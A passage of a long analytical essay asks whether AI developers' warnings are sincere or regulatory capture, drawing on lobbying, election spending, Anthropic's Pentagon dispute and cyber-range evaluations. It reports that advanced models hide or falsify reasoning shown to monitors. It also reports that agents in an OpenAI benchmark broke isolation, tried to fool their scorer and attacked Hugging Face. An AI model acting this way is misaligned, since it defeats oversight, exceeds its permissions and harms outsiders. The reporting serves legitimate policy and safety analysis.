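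Even so, long-held fears don't prove that a warning is honest, and Amodei's position has changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described the risks at length but warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating them in a quasi-religious way. Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei then considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would not slow down. By September, he was calling for a slowdown.

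Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. 锦缎 accepted that both dangers were real but added a third reason, that Anthropic was about to sell shares while its growth was slowing and needed a flattering explanation. The timing fits either account, and Quartz had already described the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

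Scientists outside the companies share many of these fears, which makes it hard to argue that the companies invented them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which examines the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Outside scientists also often have to rely on developers' own test results, so their agreement with the companies is less independent than it looks.

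Employees are worried too. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is bad publicity for the companies. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

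The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't tell us what share of thousands of employees agree. But one of their claims has support on the record, namely that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning was diminishing, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning.

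Employees are also a poor sample of expert opinion, because people who fear AI may choose to work where they can do something about it. If 10% of qualified engineers thought AI could cause a catastrophe, and they were nine times as likely as the others to join a particular company, half of that company's engineers would hold that view even if none of them had seen anything alarming at work. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some say this to show they will fit in. Employees' fears are therefore good evidence that the belief is sincere but much weaker evidence that it is true. They are more informative when people who arrived unworried become worried after working with the models.

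Sincere people can also reason their way to convenient conclusions. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI pursued huge amounts of computing power because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the outcome, and he now gives a similar reason for working on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If motivated reasoning is at work here, it probably affects what developers believe about the remedy more than what they believe about the danger. It is convenient for them to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need an expert guardian and that their own company can safely fill that role.

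### What a warning costs

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, which economists call a costly signal. But a loss alone doesn't show that the warning is sincere, because the company may gain more than it loses. Suppose an action costs a company C in lost business and brings it B in trust, sales or political favour. A company that cares only about profit will act when B is greater than C. A company that also fears its model will act when B + D is greater than C, where D is the value it places on making a disaster less likely. The action therefore distinguishes the two companies only when C is greater than B but less than B + D.

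For example, if a delay costs $500 million and earns goodwill worth $600 million, both companies would delay. If the goodwill is worth only $100 million, the company that cares only about profit would refuse, and the frightened one would delay if it valued the added safety at more than the remaining $400 million.

Anthropic's six-week delay is among the best candidates for a costly signal. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that its main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. But securing the weights also protects the company's most valuable property, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when he announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). If investors were right that the news was good for the company, the delay's benefits to Anthropic at least matched its costs, and the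 delay is weak evidence that the warnings are sincere. That inference is shaky, because the essay announcing the delay contained other news and Anthropic had to decide before it could see the market's reaction.

Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company might make this promise because it is frightened but still has to compete, or because it wants credit for a small sacrifice. Puel judged Anthropic's unilateral commitments in September unprecedented for a laboratory but modest.

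A company that invites evaluators inside risks exposing its secrets and mistakes, though 锦缎 compares the arrangement to a banking licence, which would reassure customers in finance and medicine. Admitting failure has less commercial appeal. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, and Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's agents had violated the spirit of their training. Both could have blamed human attackers or said nothing.

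Other gestures require developers to give up much less. Pachocki signed a July letter asking the US government to pace AI development, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarked that his warning seems odd coming from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so it commits them to little.

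Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, less generously, says the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. A forced sacrifice doesn't reveal the company's motives. When the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days in June, for example, the company suffered a loss it had not chosen.

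### What sincerity predicts

If developers are sincere, they should tell officials in private what they say in public, including the embarrassing parts. They should give testers they did not choose early access to a model and enough time to find problems, and accept the publication of unfavourable results. They should also support binding rules that slow them down, even when a bill is close to passing and would burden them more than their smaller rivals.

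A developer can sincerely fear its own models and still oppose a badly written safety bill or take profitable work. A frightened company and a self-interested one could both support tests of open-weight models or limits on chip sales to China, so those positions don't show which motive a company has. If the argument about racing is right, even a frightened company will hold a model back only briefly while its rivals press ahead, and will ask for a law instead.

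A sincere developer should also adjust its warnings whether the evidence points to more risk or less. If careful trials find that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons, the company should say so prominently and relax the safeguards that are no longer needed, even though the result makes its model look less powerful.

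## Whether the developers' lobbying fits a capture strategy

The developers' political records differ too much for one motive to explain them all. OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023, then asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It first helped narrow a California safety bill and later asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Google and Meta mostly opposed binding state rules. Some of this lobbying is consistent with seeking the costly rules that David Sacks describes, and some with seeking the weak rules that most of Wei's interviewees feared.

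### OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Five weeks later Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. The evidence was a paper the company had sent to the European Commission in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as its GPT-3 should not count as high-risk just because someone could use it in a risky way. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk on that basis, although it gave their makers other duties.

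Altman's two positions are compatible, because a company can want licences for much stronger future models and still think GPT-3 fairly harmless, which it was. But the European rule was already in a draft law and would have bound OpenAI, while the American licence was only an idea. A company would also behave this way if it publicly supported regulation while privately lobbying to weaken it.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, and said that such rules should come from Congress. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership in which federal experts would test developers' models for national security risks. In return, participating developers would get protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models.

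In this exchange, OpenAI would have gained relief from state law while offering little new, because it had already agreed in August 2024 to give the American testing institute access to its models. Two months after OpenAI proposed the exchange, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, so he had dropped his 2023 licensing idea.

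OpenAI's case for national rules has some merit. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and federal testers with classified knowledge can probably judge a weapons risk better than California officials. But OpenAI proposed replacing the state duties with a voluntary arrangement, and its argument would be much stronger if it had proposed a federal duty instead.

OpenAI was friendlier to state laws once they had passed. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was "pleased" with SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI law, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Lehane had earlier asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had a testing agreement with the federal centre or had signed the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had supported the bill, said OpenAI had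 sent him a subpoena demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was behind its critics.

### Anthropic

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted small developers but not Anthropic's next models. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the state to penalise companies after a disaster rather than enforce safety rules beforehand, and it objected to a new state agency for frontier models. The legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the enforcement powers. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed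 the bill, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

This episode doesn't fully support either side. Anthropic helped to remove the agency and the advance enforcement, which a company that wanted to keep rivals out would have welcomed. But its support for the final bill was half-hearted, and a company badly frightened of its own models might have supported it more strongly.

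Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that the company withheld its support until the bill included an exemption for smaller firms. That counts against Sacks's charge, but Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing the bill. It said the law would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, which is close to what the former congressional staffer told Wei large companies would try to do.

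Developers responded similarly to New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law. In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark said publicly that he worried the act's fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote it, replied that the act did not apply to those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, then signed it that December. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the signed act and asked for a federal law as well.

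The attempt to block state laws is a better test, because Anthropic argued against its own convenience. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have freed Anthropic and other developers from laws like SB 53. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump tried again in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused and won a seat in the state senate.

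By July 2026 Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. Anthropic (2026) repeated Amodei's call for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and asked for civil penalties to enforce safe practices. These proposals are far closer to the licensing that Sacks describes than anything the company supported in 2024. By 2026 its models had become much better at hacking, and it had become one of the richest companies in the industry, so it could afford rules that would have hurt it two years earlier. Either concern about safety or a capture strategy could therefore explain why its position changed when it did.

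### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, Meta partly because it published the weights of its best models at the time and could not have met the shutdown requirement. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on state laws. Gizmodo reported that Meta later called SB 53 a step in the right direction. If these companies were seeking capture, it was the kind that keeps rules weak. Large incumbents opposed rules that could have burdened their smaller competitors, which is evidence against the view that the whole industry favours regulation for that purpose.

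Elon Musk, by contrast, supported SB 1047 even though it would have bound xAI. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, so his support may well have been sincere. But xAI was then behind the leaders and stood to gain from a law that slowed them down. He and Sacks later worked for the president, which 404 Media describes as "a much better way to influence AI regulation" than warnings.

| Measure | Were small developers exempt? | Supporters, and whether it would bind them | Opponents |
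|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label for general-purpose AI, EU draft (2022–23) | The risk class did not depend on the developer's size | None of these developers | OpenAI |
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Yes, if a model cost under $100 million to train | Musk: yes. Anthropic, hesitantly: yes | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53, California (2025, law) | From the main duties, below $500 million in revenue | Anthropic: yes | OpenAI sought another way to comply |
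| RAISE Act, New York (2025, law) | Yes, by a similar threshold after amendment | Anthropic and OpenAI, after signature: yes | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | It would have freed firms of every size | Google, Meta, Microsoft: freed, not bound | Anthropic |
| Federal testing with relief from state rules (2025, proposal) | Any developer could stay out | OpenAI: only if it volunteered | None recorded |

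### Money in the 2026 elections

Groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to data from the tracker Tech Influence Watch reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of these groups are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Its broader measure includes groups that do not have to name their donors.

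Two networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

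Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first in February, it said the group would oppose overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, and that this would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Anthropic also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The group's programme also included tighter chip export controls.

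Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of its February gift for election advertising, which most news outlets had assumed it would fund. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked how the gift squared with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic may therefore have had to impose the restriction, and until it was disclosed, Public First seemed to have more money for the elections than it did. The restriction does not apply to individuals. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, and Anthropic's employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to a committee described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*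 (2026).

The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, with a slightly lower total, found that this race took about two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act six months earlier, yet its president, Brockman, was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders were glad to see binding rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that such spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

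Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

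The two networks' aims differ, but their money is weak evidence of anyone's sincerity because the donors could easily afford it. Anthropic's $40 million equals about five and a half hours of revenue at its August rate. The company spent even less on direct lobbying. Gizmodo, citing Politico, puts that spending at $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the amount in the previous quarter. Companies spend such sums on policies they believe in as well as on policies that will make them money.

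### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon harmed the company more. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but the dispute began when it refused to drop two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk", a finding that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier's product as a security danger. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's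 products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that Claude did not present a meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, but it cannot escalate a contract dispute by telling other agencies to cut ties with the company and forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains.

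On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

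On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

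This dispute is the best evidence against the theory that Anthropic warns officials to win their favour, because the company refused a clause that its largest potential government customer called essential. Anthropic's defence contract was small relative to its revenue, but the label also threatened its sales to every company that does defence work, and nobody could have known in February how the courts would rule. The refusal may have won some goodwill among its staff and among customers who dislike military uses of AI, but probably not enough to make a public fight with the president commercially sensible.

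It is less useful for judging the warnings themselves. Anthropic was objecting to what the state might do with a model that works as intended, and someone could hold that principle firmly while exaggerating the risk of biological weapons or runaway agents. A critic can also argue that the company wanted a veto over the government, which is a stranger aim than a subsidy but still a form of power. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks.

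### Moonshot's lower hacking score

The Chinese developer Moonshot has little to gain from American licensing, and it also gave up some of its model's hacking ability. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights in November. Leaving knowledge out of the training data is one of the few precautions open to a developer that publishes its weights.

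The sacrifice was modest, since the previous model had scored 33% and Moonshot kept 48 of the 57.5 points it could have gained. Moonshot may also have hoped to reassure foreign customers or avoid bans abroad, and announcing the original score advertised how capable the model could have been. Still, a developer that thought talk of AI hacking was an American marketing trick would have had no obvious reason to make its product worse at hacking. Moonshot's decision suggests that the companies Sacks accuses are not the only ones concerned about AI hacking.

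### What the developers gained

Government contracts went to developers regardless of how strongly they warned about their own models. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement later lost much of its value, while OpenAI continued to build closer ties with the military. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

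A seat in the talks on testing rules is a more valuable prize. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and those present agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Theories of capture describe this kind of closed bargaining. But company size seems to have mattered more than warnings, since Meta and Nvidia had seats without Anthropic's record of warnings, and Anthropic had one despite being on the Pentagon's blacklist.

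That month, smaller and open-source developers complained that such frameworks could entrench closed models that customers would regard as "government-approved". According to Nolan's sources, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others thought it would hurt them, because they couldn't get the government's approval even if they wanted it. Both effects are plausible, and the lack of approval would matter most with cautious buyers such as banks and public agencies. Outsiders can't read the framework or tell which company, if any, asked for the exclusion.

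Developers can also profit from any say in choosing trusted partners, the organisations that receive a powerful model early, because they can reward their best customers with a head start. Anthropic picked its own partners for Claude Mythos Preview in April. But by late June OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the administration had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In August the list of trusted partners under the new framework was still secret.

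The same article describes an industry nervous of the government it had supposedly captured. After the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market, other companies hesitated to ask the White House what its policy was, in case they were next. An adviser to several frontier developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Their trade association wanted a formal process instead of one-off decisions. Such a process might suit large companies best, but any company whose product a government can withdraw without explanation would want one too.

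### Predictions and observations

In the table, "entry barriers" means capture through rules that keep rivals out, and "weak rules" means capture through rules that hardly bind anyone.

| Prediction | Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers: the developer resists exemptions for small firms | Anthropic wanted the SB 53 exemption | Counts against entry barriers, though exemptions also help a bill to pass |
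| Entry barriers: it seeks licensing and mandatory tests | Anthropic did in 2026, but helped weaken SB 1047 in 2024 | **Fits both capture and sincerity** |
| Entry barriers: it backs rules that match its own practice | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 | **Fits both** |
| Weak rules: it praises regulation but works for lighter or voluntary rules | OpenAI in Brussels, and in its March 2025 proposal | Weak rules |
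| Weak rules: it tries to block state laws | Google, Meta and Microsoft did; Anthropic opposed the ban | Weak rules for the first three, sincerity for Anthropic |
| Partnership: it avoids fights with the government | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Counts strongly against partnership as Anthropic's main aim |
| Partnership: it supports controls on foreign rivals | Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports | **Fits both** |
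| Marketing: it preserves the dangerous skills that customers will pay for | Moonshot gave up part of its model's hacking ability | Sincerity, weakly |
| Sincerity: it accepts binding rules that cost it something | Musk backed SB 1047; Anthropic's support was hesitant | Sincerity, weakly; xAI also stood to gain if the leaders slowed |

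## What independent evidence says about the dangers

We can judge whether the models are dangerous from outsiders' findings, but not from lobbying records. Outsiders have learned a lot about hacking, a surprising amount about models that exceed their instructions, and rather little about automated research and biological weapons. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all four dangers.

Almost all of these outsiders needed a developer's cooperation, so their independence is a matter of degree. A tester who runs the model relies less on the developer's word than one who reads the developer's records, and someone who has only the developer's account relies on it entirely.

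### Hacking in the laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview around the time Anthropic announced in April that it was holding the model back. The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

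A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

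With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and it finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished it, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

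These ranges were easier than many real targets because no defenders were watching the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model initial access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it access to their networks. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the model would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

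AISI's newest range is a better test because its network has stronger security controls and no way in planted by the designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on an AISI cyber range, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The small sample matters less here because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not count on the same help.

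The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. The NCSC had advised AISI on its harder ranges, so its reaction is not fully independent.

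AISI has also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast these skills grow. In November 2025 it thought they were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump. The Zero Energy result makes a one-off jump seem less likely, although AISI used a different range and had not yet tested other companies' newest models on it.

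### Whether Mythos was a leap

A model can be dangerous even if it is a smaller advance than its developer claimed. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a large advance in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, but a model may be much better at one than the other. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

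To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI had little doubt that Mythos Preview was the more capable model.

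Epoch AI found out why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Other tests were so easy for both models that the scores could hardly differ.

The index still depends partly on the developers. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, including AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark, for which Anthropic supplied the Mythos score. I would give the seven-month figure less weight than the direction of the change, which AISI's tests support without Anthropic's help.

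Organisations recorded many more serious vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, but the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The partners' access included a large allowance of free use. May's total was 3.6 times the 2025 average, and the organisations might have found just as many flaws by searching 3.6 times as hard with an older model.

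Experience with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that older tools had already found many of its flaws. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview examined it. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools did. The security startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That gives some support to David Sacks's argument that comparable models were already available, although recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

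Some of Anthropic's partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Partners who receive a model free and early are likely to judge it less harshly, but even curl's maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. Epoch AI thought this was probably the main practical gain, since people waste less time on flaws that don't exist.

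Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting flaws. Its claim that the model was also unusually good at finding them has weaker support, because nobody has publicly compared the models on the same budget. The danger soon extended beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI's models were close behind in spring and had beaten a harder range by December.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

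Criminals and hostile states may lack access to a model's best abilities, or may not use them. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By November software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Yet on 3 November Martin (2026) reported, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

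Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using software that lets AI agents do much of the work. Security testers had built that software to probe their own defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They reportedly used one such program in a break-in at the European Commission.

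The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited was "new or novel". AI gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but it made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they work.

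The FBI also warned, on 5 December, that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Both agencies want organisations to improve their security and so have a reason to sound alarmed, but neither sells an AI model. A "marked rise" is hard to assess without a number.

The methods were old, so ordinary precautions still work, which counts against the more dramatic predictions. But many organisations don't take those precautions. A company that has ignored a flaw for years may have been safe only because no attacker had time to look for it, but an AI agent has plenty of time to look.

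These attacks support the general warning that AI helps hackers. They are weaker evidence for holding back a particular model, since the attackers used models that anyone could download or illegally rent. The illegal resale suggests that people can get around developers' account checks.

### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

In the summer of 2026, three developers and a government laboratory disclosed that models had taken hostile action against real people or organisations during hacking tests. People outside the developer have been able to confirm more about some cases than others.

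| Who ran or commissioned the test | Models involved | Who first noticed | Who outside the developer has examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | Hugging Face, the target | METR and a researcher from Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models and an internal one | Anthropic, when it searched old records | METR has agreed to investigate |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not public in early August | No published investigation by early August |
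| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's security team | AISI, which ran the test itself |

OpenAI's case was the largest. On 8 July it began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But roughly 1,200 of them found each other on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

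Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the trouble began with the agents assigned to them. These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, shared what they learned and divided up the work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

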